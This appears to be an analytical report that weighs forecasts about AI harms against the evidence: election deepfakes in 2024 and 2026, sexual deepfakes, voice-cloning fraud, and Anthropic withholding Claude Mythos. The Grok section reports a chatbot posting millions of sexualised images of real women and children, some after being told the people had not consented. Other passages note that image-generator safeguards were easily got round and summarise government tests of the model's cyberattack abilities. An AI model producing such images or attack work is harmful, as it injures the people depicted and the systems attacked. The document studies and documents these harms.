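The robocall was one of 78 cases in Wired magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan examined all of them after the US vote. They assessed whether each item's maker apparently intended to deceive, and estimated how much it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

They classified a case as deceptive if, for example, it showed a candidate saying something the candidate never said. They classified parody, campaigns' open use of AI, and wrong answers from chatbots as not deceptive. Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no deceptive intent. Another four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 political deceptions in a year of voting worldwide.

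Campaigning was the most common honest use. In 19 of the 22 campaigning cases, candidates or their supporters seemed to want to improve their campaign material rather than mislead anyone. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read his typed messages at meetings. Venezuelan journalists presented news through AI avatars so that the government could not punish them.

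For the 39 deceptive cases, the alternative to AI was to hire a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost at no more than a few hundred dollars each time. At $300 apiece, all 39 would have cost

39 × $300 = $11,700

which is a trivial sum for a government or a national campaign. One video that Wired had listed as AI turned out to feature a hired actor, so at least one propagandist had already chosen the older method.

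These estimates are the researchers' own, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more to change the conclusion for well-funded groups. The difference matters more for amateurs, because a teenager with a grudge who would readily spend a dollar and 20 minutes may be deterred by a few hundred dollars and a week's wait. The estimates also apply to one-off items. Someone who wanted 500 different recordings, each naming the listener's own polling station, would save far more by using AI, but no such campaign appears among the cases.

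Deciding what counts as deceptive is harder than estimating costs. In Indonesia, supporters of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, used AI-generated cartoon avatars to make him seem likable, and he won the presidency. A count of deceptive items would leave out these avatars because they were obviously cartoons, yet they may have influenced more voters than any of the forgeries.

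Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before 2024 that AI would not bring a flood of effective misinformation, so they were also checking their own forecast. But when they realised that the four scams affected the total, they published a correction to their original claim that most uses were not deceptive.

### Other counts from the same year

Kapoor and Narayanan compared deepfakes with "cheap fakes", which are misleading edits that need no AI. One edited Indian video removed the word "not" so that the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi seemed to predict a victory for the prime minister. In the United States, the News Literacy Project's record of election misinformation included about seven times as many cases of cheap fakes as of AI content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

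Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated in 2024. In September of that year, American intelligence officials said AI had not "revolutionized" foreign influence operations. A Russian group, Storm-1516, had a woman falsely accuse Kamala Harris on camera of injuring her in a hit-and-run. Tuquero, who collected these findings, also quotes Purdue University political scientist Daniel Schiff as saying there was no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places. Political experts at the University of Virginia had feared that timing a year earlier.

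Schiff and his colleagues at Purdue maintain the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of 70 deepfakes from the 2024 presidential race by whether they looked realistic and whether they flattered or attacked their subject.

| | Attacks the subject | Flatters the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 11.6% | 10.1% |
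| Unrealistic | 34.8% | 43.5% |

The 2018 forecasts concerned realistic attacks (the top left cell). Far more of the sample was obvious fantasy, such as images rallying support for Donald Trump with P'Nut, a pet squirrel whose killing by the authorities had angered Trump's supporters. Wack and colleagues suggest that these images work through humour and emotion, since viewers can enjoy the association without believing that the squirrel endorsed Trump.

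The percentages correspond to 8 realistic attacks among 69 classified items. Even if the sample were random, with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 21%. The researchers also report that realistic attacks were no more likely to be made with newer AI tools than with older editing methods. They infer that generative AI may be less useful for deception than people had thought, but eight cases are too few to support much of a comparison between tools.

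These figures seem to conflict with the 78-case study, in which half of the items were deceptive, because the two teams measured different things. A realistic video that flatters a candidate can deceive people too. The Wired database also covered the whole world and recorded cases that journalists had found newsworthy. Both studies still found that realistic attacks on candidates, the kind of deepfake people feared most, were fairly rare among known cases.

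### What a list of known cases can miss

Both databases contain only cases that somebody noticed. The New Hampshire call became famous because it went to thousands of strangers, some of whom complained. A fake recording that circulates in one religious community's private message groups might never reach a journalist or Meta's fact-checkers, who mostly rate public posts.

Comparing lists can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases and share m of them, the estimated total is

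N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Wired listed 78 cases, and the German Marshall Fund, a research institute, listed 133, although its list began in September 2023. The overlap between the lists can be used to estimate the total number of cases, including those on neither list. If 60 cases were on both, the total would be about 173, and if 30 were, it would be about 346. This method assumes that the lists are independent, but both would tend to miss fakes that never made the news, so the true number could be much higher.

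Even many hidden fakes would not necessarily have a large effect on a national election. A fake generally has to reach millions of people to move millions of votes, and that is hard to do unnoticed. The objection that fakes can spread unseen through private channels is therefore stronger for local contests and small communities than for a presidential race.

Counts are also poor measures of harm, because a database would list the Slovak recording and a cartoon that 40 people saw as one entry each. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) tried to separate harmful content from less harmful content. They examined 112 articles that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 about false content that AI had or might have produced. People in Britain had seen the items tens of millions of times. The researchers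 judged that 46 of the items could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest or financial loss, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so.

In 24 of those 66 cases, the reason was that too few people believed the claim, and in another 19 it was that the subject was unimportant. This approach is better than counting views, but the researchers still judged "potential" themselves and did not measure what the audience did next. The fact-checkers were unequivocal about AI's role in only 33 of the 112 cases.

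### Did precautions keep the 2024 numbers low?

Governments and companies did a lot in 2024 to prevent the predicted harm. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections. Meta required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads, TikTok labelled some AI content automatically, and OpenAI banned political campaigning with its tools. Meta and OpenAI said their image generators had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates. Schiff told Tuquero he thought these efforts mattered.

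Safeguards in AI image generators may have limited election deepfakes, but refused requests are weak evidence that they did. Many of the people who asked for a picture of Trump or Harris probably wanted a joke, and anyone determined to deceive could use another program. The safeguards also had gaps. PolitiFact's journalists easily got Meta's AI to make pictures that would have supported the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Ohio.

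Outsiders can directly test what chatbots refuse to do. Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, gave six chatbots election-related requests, including some for deceptive images, such as a dumpster full of ballots. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that the chatbots did well at rejecting conspiracy theories. But a chatbot can correct a false claim in conversation and still create an image that supports it, so that result does not show that the image safeguards work.

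The 2026 midterms allow a rough comparison with 2024, because some of the restraints on deepfakes had weakened by then. According to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), Meta and X had replaced professional fact-checkers with user-written notes. There was still no federal rule on AI in political messages, although 28 states now had laws on it, most requiring disclosure. If deepfakes had been useless to campaigns in 2024, their use should have stayed low in 2026.

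### Politicians who call real evidence fake

Chesney and Citron's second forecast, that people would dismiss real evidence as fake, depends only on the public knowing that deepfakes exist. Several politicians have behaved as they predicted. Trump falsely claimed that AI had generated a video montage of his verbal slips, and later that it had generated the crowd in a photo of Harris supporters. In September 2024, when CNN linked Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, to offensive comments on a pornography forum, he blamed AI. According to Tuquero, an expert told a local television station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible".

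Robinson lost by almost 15 percentage points, but he might have lost by more if he had confessed. *The Liar's Dividend*, by the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno in the *American Political Science Review*, tested whether the excuse works by comparing it with other responses. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals. Some were told that the politician had called the story fake, and others that he had apologised or stayed silent.

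Politicians who called a true story fake won back some support, including among people from the other party, and did better than those who apologized or stayed silent. The tactic worked when participants had read about the scandal but mostly failed when they had seen a video of it. It did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

The video result matters most for deepfakes, and it counts against the original forecast. But it may not last, because the researchers ran the experiments before realistic AI video was cheap and common. People who have since watched a lot of it may find it easier to doubt a real recording. Participants also read a politician's denial only once and did not hear friends or television hosts repeat it.

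In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (September 2026), Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, still said that the main harm was that bad actors could dismiss real material as another deepfake, rather than that AI would dupe people. Sarah Kreps, who had tested GPT-2's news stories on readers, added that constant vigilance is tiring and may lead people to assume that everything is fake until someone proves otherwise. Both claims are plausible, and a new version of the video experiment could test them fairly cheaply.

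### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

In March 2026 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an ad that used AI to imitate the face and voice of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. The ad showed him smiling at the camera and saying that "radicalised white men" were the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Talarico had written those words on social media years earlier, but the ad also included made-up remarks in which he approved of his own posts. The label "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner.

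Other ads went further, including one by Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, in which a fake Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator, said, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." Reuters describes both ads and three made by a local Republican committee in Virginia, which suggests how cheap the technology had become.

Some of the AI ads were not meant to look real. They showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman, and Steve Hilton, who lost the race for governor of California, fighting as a gladiator. Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, notes that many of the ads relied on humour and exaggeration. Total spending on AI ads therefore does not measure spending on deception.

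Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, counted the ads three times during the campaign.

| Count in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share of ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Share of ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 70% | 52% |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
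| October | 220 | More than $137 million | About 80% | More than 70% |

The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and the September figures from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). For October, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the number of ads, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the missing disclaimers.

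The researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and checking suspicious images in the ads they already tracked. They stress that their totals are too low, because no federal law requires a label and a well-made AI ad may look like any other. Their method could also exaggerate the growth a little, since journalists paid more attention to AI ads as the election approached, but most of the growth is probably real. Of the 33 ads in the first count, 20 had appeared since the start of April.

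After the election the estimate rose to $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 cycle, with 90% of the ads coming from groups affiliated with the Republicans. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, takes these figures from a report by the journalism institute Poynter. The ratio is so large mainly because the starting point was so low:

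$187,000,000 / 3,000 ≈ $62,000

In May, identified AI ads accounted for only about 1% of Wesleyan's total for the election cycle, which was approaching $2 billion.

Republicans seem to have dominated the use of deepfakes partly because Trump's White House had already published scores of AI videos and memes, and the party's candidates followed its example. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and about losing their own jobs to AI, which also seems to have held Democrats back. The best-known Democratic exception was California governor Gavin Newsom, who used deepfakes to mock Trump.

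In 2026 the main users of election deepfakes were candidates and party committees, which put their names to the ads and ran them for months. Chesney and Citron had worried instead about a forger who releases one devastating fake shortly before the vote. The campaigns' approach gave their opponents time to reply, but the campaigns also paid to reach an audience, which had been the main obstacle for most AI propagandists.

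The Talarico ads are also hard to classify as simply true or false. An ad that Ken Paxton, his Republican opponent, released later in the year also had a synthetic Talarico deliver real remarks, but it changed some of the wording and removed some of the context. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative feelings even in a viewer who knows it never happened. Labels may not help much, since Schiff told Reuters that, according to research, disclaimers do not stop false ads from persuading people.

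### Did the ads change votes?

In March, strategists and experts told Reuters that the ads appeared to be effective. But in November the Republicans suffered heavy losses, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate seat. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that, according to Republican strategists, campaigns were still learning how to use AI. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the* (2026) also concludes that the ads did not seem to affect the result, although experts told the broadcaster that the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust.

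The results rule out the possibility that AI ads were so powerful that the party using them would win regardless of other conditions, but they cannot show that the ads had no effect. Talarico won with the ads running against him, and nobody knows how many votes he would have received without them. He may also have attracted so many deepfakes because he was a strong candidate. If a party buys its harshest ads in the seats it most fears losing, AI ads and defeats will be correlated even if every ad wins votes.

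Comparing many contests does not solve the problem, because too many other things affect each one. Suppose that analysts can predict the result of a race without AI ads to within about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation), and that they compare equal numbers of races with and without such ads. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, they would need

n = 2 × (2.8 × 5 / d)²

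races in each group. For an effect of 1 point, n is 392. For an effect of 0.3 points, which could still decide a very close race, it is about 4,360. In 2026 Americans voted in about 470 congressional races altogether.

The effect could also involve a lot of votes without being visible. One earlier estimate for television was about 6 votes for every $1,000 of advertising. At that rate, $187 million would gain

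187,000 × 6 ≈ 1.1 million votes

across the whole country. The true figure is probably lower, because each additional ad tends to achieve less than the last and the other side advertises too. But even a million votes, spread over hundreds of contests, would be hard to see in a year when the national mood had turned against the party that bought the ads.

Most of those votes would not be due to AI, because a campaign without AI would have spent the money on ordinary attack ads. The fair comparison is therefore with the same attack in a conventional form. For Paxton's ad, that might be a narrator reading Talarico's actual words as they appear on the screen. Kreps thought this would have served Paxton better, because voters of both parties distrust AI and the fake risked turning that distrust against him. If she is right, the AI version may have lost him votes.

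A party committee could test whether the AI version of an ad affects voters differently from the conventional version by showing each in different, randomly chosen areas and then surveying voters. Some campaigns may have run such tests privately, but no public result exists for the midterms.

The claim that the ads damaged trust is even harder to check, because trust in American politicians and institutions was falling before AI ads became common. An analyst quoted by PolitiFact said that candidates have to spend time answering false stories instead of presenting their own message. Researchers could measure this more concrete harm, for example by comparing how targeted and untargeted candidates divided their speeches and advertising between the two.

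### Verdicts for 2024 and 2026

The evidence from 2024 does not support the forecast that deepfakes would sway elections. Some people used them to deceive, but known fakes were few, most had modest audiences, and cruder methods were more common. A fake powerful enough to change a national result would almost certainly have left traces that journalists and researchers could find. The Slovak recording of 2023 remains the best candidate for a deepfake that affected an election, but its effect is unproven. Precautions may have reduced the number of fakes in 2024, but nobody has shown by how much.

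The World Economic Forum's ranking is not yet testable because it covered all misinformation and did not specify what damage would count as severe. This is still true now that its two-year deadline has passed.

Chesney and Citron's forecast about the liar's dividend is partly supported. Politicians have called real evidence fake, and experiments show that this can help them when the evidence is a written report but helps little when it is video, which deepfakes were expected to discredit.

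The first three links in the 2018 forecast held for 2026: convincing fakes were cheap, national party committees used them against opponents, and campaigns paid to show them to voters. No one can yet test whether the fakes changed any result, so the forecast does not qualify as "early".

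## Sexual deepfakes and voice-cloning fraud, 2017 to 2026

People were using deepfakes to make pornography before fears arose about their use in elections. On 2 November 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum for swapping the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. Less than six weeks later, Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here*, described a video that used the actress Gal Gadot's face. She warned that it would soon be "trivially easy" to make believable videos of people doing things they had never done, including having sex.

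That was partly a report of existing harm and partly a forecast that many more people would soon be able to cause it. The forecast came true quickly. As Cole later recalled in VICE, forum members had built a user-friendly program called FakeApp by mid-January 2018. Reddit closed the forum on 7 February, but other websites and forums took its place.

### The 2019 count

Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, searched for deepfake videos in June and July 2019. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reported 14,678 of them, almost twice as many as the company had found seven months earlier. Websites devoted to deepfake pornography hosted 13,254 and mainstream pornography sites another 802, together 96% of the total. On the five largest dedicated sites, the makers had used only women's faces.

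The 96% is a share of the deepfakes Deeptrace could find. Searching YouTube for "deepfake" mostly returned videos about deepfakes, so Deeptrace relied on channels that specialised in making them and would have missed a fake political clip on an ordinary channel. But even if it had missed nine out of ten non-pornographic deepfakes, pornography would still have made up about 69% of the total.

Their finding that 99% of the women were entertainers is less reliable, because the researchers looked up each woman's profession in Wikidata, a public database that mainly covers well-known people. Wikidata would not have listed a student whose classmate had made a fake of her, and the video would probably have stayed in a private chat anyway.

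The same report describes DeepNude, an app released on 23 June 2019 that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. It did not work on photos of men. A critical article four days later brought so many visitors that the website crashed. The makers withdrew the app, saying "the world is not ready for DeepNude", but other people were already sharing copies. In July the makers sold the business for $30,000. Ajder and colleagues predicted that the software would keep spreading and would make such images easy to produce.

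### How much attention the warnings got

Danielle Citron, who had co-written the 2018 warning about elections, told Deeptrace that sexual deepfakes were "terrifying, embarrassing, demeaning, and silencing" and could make it hard for a woman to keep a job or stay online.

Elections still got more attention. Ajder and colleagues observed that much media coverage was about threats to democracy and cyberattacks, and the foreword to their own report warned that democracies were at risk. In its report on the count, Fortune (2019) said many experts feared an attempt to sway the 2020 presidential election. VICE was an exception, stressing that people still used deepfakes for their original purpose, harassing women.

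American states responded to both warnings. In 2019, Virginia and California passed laws against sexual deepfakes, and Texas and California passed laws against deceptive election deepfakes. Publishing sexual deepfakes did not become a federal crime until May 2025, almost seven and a half years after Cole's article.

### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok has a public account on X, so anyone could reply to a woman's photo with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same conversation. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions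 of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, separately estimated how many of the images were sexual.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| Period examined | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear |
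| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Even at the lower estimate, Grok was posting as many sexualised images every two hours as all the deepfake videos Deeptrace had found in 2019. (A still image takes less work than a video, so the comparison is only rough.)

Neither estimate is a number of victims. One woman may appear in many images, and some images may show people who asked for the change themselves. The estimate for children is also less certain than the others. The campaign group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to all 4.6 million images from the period, a total given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*:

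101 / 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000

Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging a person's age from a picture adds more uncertainty.

On 8 January X limited Grok's image-making to paying users, and the following week it announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. These limits did not cover Grok's own app and website.

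Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how often Grok still produced sexualised images of real people on X. They collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and could analyse 50,041 in which it had made an image. In 1,526 of these (3.05%), a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok produced one. The user claimed to be the person in the picture in 57 of those cases, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%.

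The restrictions probably helped, but the fall from 65% to 3% overstates their effect. The campaign group had counted any sexualised picture, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only those that followed an explicit request about a real person.

About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. Roughly 23% seemed to be private individuals, but the software that sorted targets into categories such as celebrities, politicians and private individuals was right only 52% of the time. Most of the 839 users were responsible for one case each, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases.

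In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised deepfakes were still available on Grok's platform. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters had found that Grok would make sexualised images of people even when users told it those people had not consented.

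### Victims in the official figures

Crime statistics record very little of this. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, includes 214 that mentioned AI and concerned crimes against children. Grok produced an estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. The first figure covers complaints to one American agency and the second covers images worldwide, but a hundredfold difference still suggests that few cases lead to a complaint. The FBI also received more than 75,000 complaints about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images of the victim, but it does not separate fake images from real ones.

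Surveys can reach victims who never complain to the police. A digest of research by Indicator uses one survey of teachers and students to estimate that at least tens of thousands of deepfake cases had occurred in schools. The estimate is of cases, and a single case can involve several victims. About 60% of respondents said their school had not told them how it would handle such a case.

### Laws against the images and the apps

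The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A 2024 test on X, cited by Fontana and colleagues, supports the need for this requirement. When researchers reported non-consensual sexual images, X removed none of them within three weeks, but it quickly removed images they reported as copyright violations instead.

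MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed about a week after the Act passed, though nobody has confirmed that the Act was the reason. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that the site's users moved elsewhere. Three other websites had more contributor activity in one year than MrDeepfakes had in seven. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) partly explains why. The Act applies to platforms and to people who share the images, but not to those who request them or teach others to make them, and forum users knew this.

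These studies show the criminal ban did not cause a visible decline. They can't show whether activity would have grown faster without it, and their data come from before platforms had to remove images on request.

The European Union's ban on "nudification" systems has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It prohibits selling or using AI that makes realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or showing them in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent (text quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that sell general image generators must build in safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

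Read narrowly, this wording leaves out much of what happened on X. Only 42% of the requests that Fontana and colleagues examined involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. Many of the others were for images of a woman in a bikini or a fetish costume, which she may find just as humiliating.

A day after the EU's ban on AI nudification took effect, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification websites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Most of the sites had therefore not closed in anticipation of the ban, but one day is too short to judge its effect.

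The British regulator Ofcom began investigating X over Grok in January 2026. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. By October, it was deciding whether X had broken the law.

### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Reports of voice-cloning fraud also date from 2019. An insurer told journalists that the head of a British energy firm had sent $243,000 to criminals after a call from someone who sounded like his boss in Germany. Ajder and colleagues included the case but noted that nobody had produced a recording or other proof that the voice was synthetic.

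A case from early 2024 is much better documented. An employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues, and transferred about $25 million to the criminals behind it. Hong Kong police described the fraud publicly, and Arup later confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

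The FBI began to label complaints as "AI related" in 2025, so its figures cannot yet show a trend.

| Type of fraud in 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (often by posing as an executive) | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
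| Romance and confidence scams, including fake calls from relatives | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

The $893 million covers all losses in complaints that refer to AI, whether or not AI caused the losses. It could include money lost by a victim who only suspected that a voice was cloned, or by one who invested in a fake "AI trading" scheme run by people who used no AI. Even where criminals did use AI, they might have taken the same money with a human caller.

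The figures could also be too low, because a victim who never noticed the AI would not mention it. The FBI treats the gap between $632 million and $8.6 billion in investment losses as a sign that many victims do not realise how much AI was involved. But the same gap would appear if most of these criminals had not used AI.

Losses from scams using cloned voices of bosses and relatives would mostly appear in the last two rows, which total $49 million, or about 0.2% of all reported losses. That total also includes scams in which AI only wrote the messages. Voice cloning has clearly cost some people and companies a lot of money, but it is still a small part of officially reported fraud.

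### Why these harms need less to go right

A sexual deepfake or a fraudulent call can cause harm with only one victim, but an election deepfake has to pass all four links on a large scale.

| Link | Election deepfake | Sexual deepfake | Cloned-voice fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A convincing fake of a candidate | A recognisable picture, even if obviously fake | A voice good enough for one call |
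| Harmful use | Somebody deceives voters | Somebody makes or shares the picture without consent | Somebody impersonates a boss or relative |
| Reach | Usually thousands of voters | The victim or a few people who know her | One person who can send money |
| Changed outcome | Enough people vote differently to change the result | The victim suffers distress, isolation or damage to her work | The victim loses money |

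The last link differs most. If a fake recording takes 1% of the vote from a candidate who would have won by 5%, she still wins. But if 1,000 people each make a sexual deepfake of a different classmate, there may be 1,000 victims, and the harm to each does not depend on the others. The pictures can do harm even if nobody believes they are real. Fontana and colleagues cite a study, based on interviews with 75 people, in which victims of image-based sexual abuse described isolation and a lasting sense of threat, as well as immediate distress. That study covered real images as well as fakes.

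Grok also made the earlier steps easier. Fontana and colleagues explain that an abuser used to need a suitable tool and a photo of the victim, and then had to make the image in private and post it elsewhere. On X, the photo was often already there, and a single public request both created the image and published it.

### Verdicts, and the claim that AI warnings are exaggerated

Later evidence supports the forecast that AI would make sexual deepfakes easy to produce and that people would use them against women on a large scale. Cole and Citron identified the harm early, and Ajder and colleagues were right about the spread of undressing software. The number of victims remains unknown.

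Later evidence partly supports the fraud forecast. Ajder and colleagues expected deepfakes to give criminals new ways to deceive businesses, and the Arup case shows that this happened. However, most recorded fraud has no known connection to cloned voices or faces.

These results contradict the claim that people generally exaggerate the harms of AI. Many of the best-known forecasts did overstate the harm, but they are not a representative sample. In 2019 the press wrote more about stolen elections than about harassed women, so a list of famous warnings will tend to include the election forecast, which the 2024 evidence did not support, and omit the more accurate warning about sexual deepfakes. Adding that warning now would also bias the sample, because the harm is already known to have occurred. To find out how often such warnings come true, researchers would have to list all the warnings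 from a given year before looking at what happened.

Expertise alone does not explain which forecasts succeeded. Citron and Deeptrace both warned about elections and sexual abuse. They were right about sexual abuse, which needed only one victim at a time, but the evidence so far does not support their larger fears about elections.

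## Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026, seven years after OpenAI held back GPT-2, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public because it expected people to misuse it, this time to attack computer systems. The outcome is still only partly clear.

### What Anthropic claimed in April

Most software contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an attacker steal data or take control of a computer. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 7 April, reported that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and warned that the consequences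 for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

Anthropic gave this forecast no probability and only a loose date. It did not specify how many attacks or how much damage would count as severe, but it did give a baseline: a rough estimate that cybercrime already costs the world $500 billion a year.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, as part of Project Glasswing. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to release equally capable models once it had better safeguards. As in 2019, the press described the decision more bluntly. In a photo caption, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to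 the public* (Nolan, 2026) states that Anthropic had deemed the model "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the announcement.

As evidence, Anthropic described a few flaws that developers had already fixed. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another had lasted 16 years in widely used video software, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. For many flaws that still had no fix, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its report, which is a short code computed from the text. Nobody can work out the report from its hash. Once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed since April, although a match does not show that the flaw is serious.

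### The British government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its own results within a week. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AI Security Institute) describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to break into practice systems to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

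With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. More importantly, nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

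A newer version of Mythos later completed all of the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In February 2026 the institute had estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend. OpenAI's progress supports Anthropic's prediction that such abilities would spread, but not yet its prediction that less careful people would get them.

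### Comparison with GPT-2

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam | Attacks on computer systems |
| Evidence at the announcement | Examples of its writing and scores on language tests | Examples of fixed flaws, hashes for others and scores on cyber tests |
| Outside confirmation | University partners studied believability and misuse over the following months | A government institute published tests within a week |
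| Who had access | Everyone to the smallest version, a few research partners to larger ones | Eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| Delay | Just under nine months to the full release | Nine weeks to the release of a similar model with safeguards |

Anthropic had a stronger case for withholding Claude Mythos in April 2026 than OpenAI had for withholding GPT-2. GPT-2's text could do harm only if people believed it and acted on it, and no one had shown that they would. A cyberattack can succeed without persuading anyone, so a test in which a model breaks into a network comes much closer to demonstrating the harm.

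Delaying Mythos could also achieve more than delaying GPT-2 did in 2019. Researchers used the earlier delay to study GPT-2, but they could not stop misleading text from fooling readers. Developers who learn of software flaws during the Mythos delay can fix them, and no model can then exploit those flaws in updated copies.

### The public release in June

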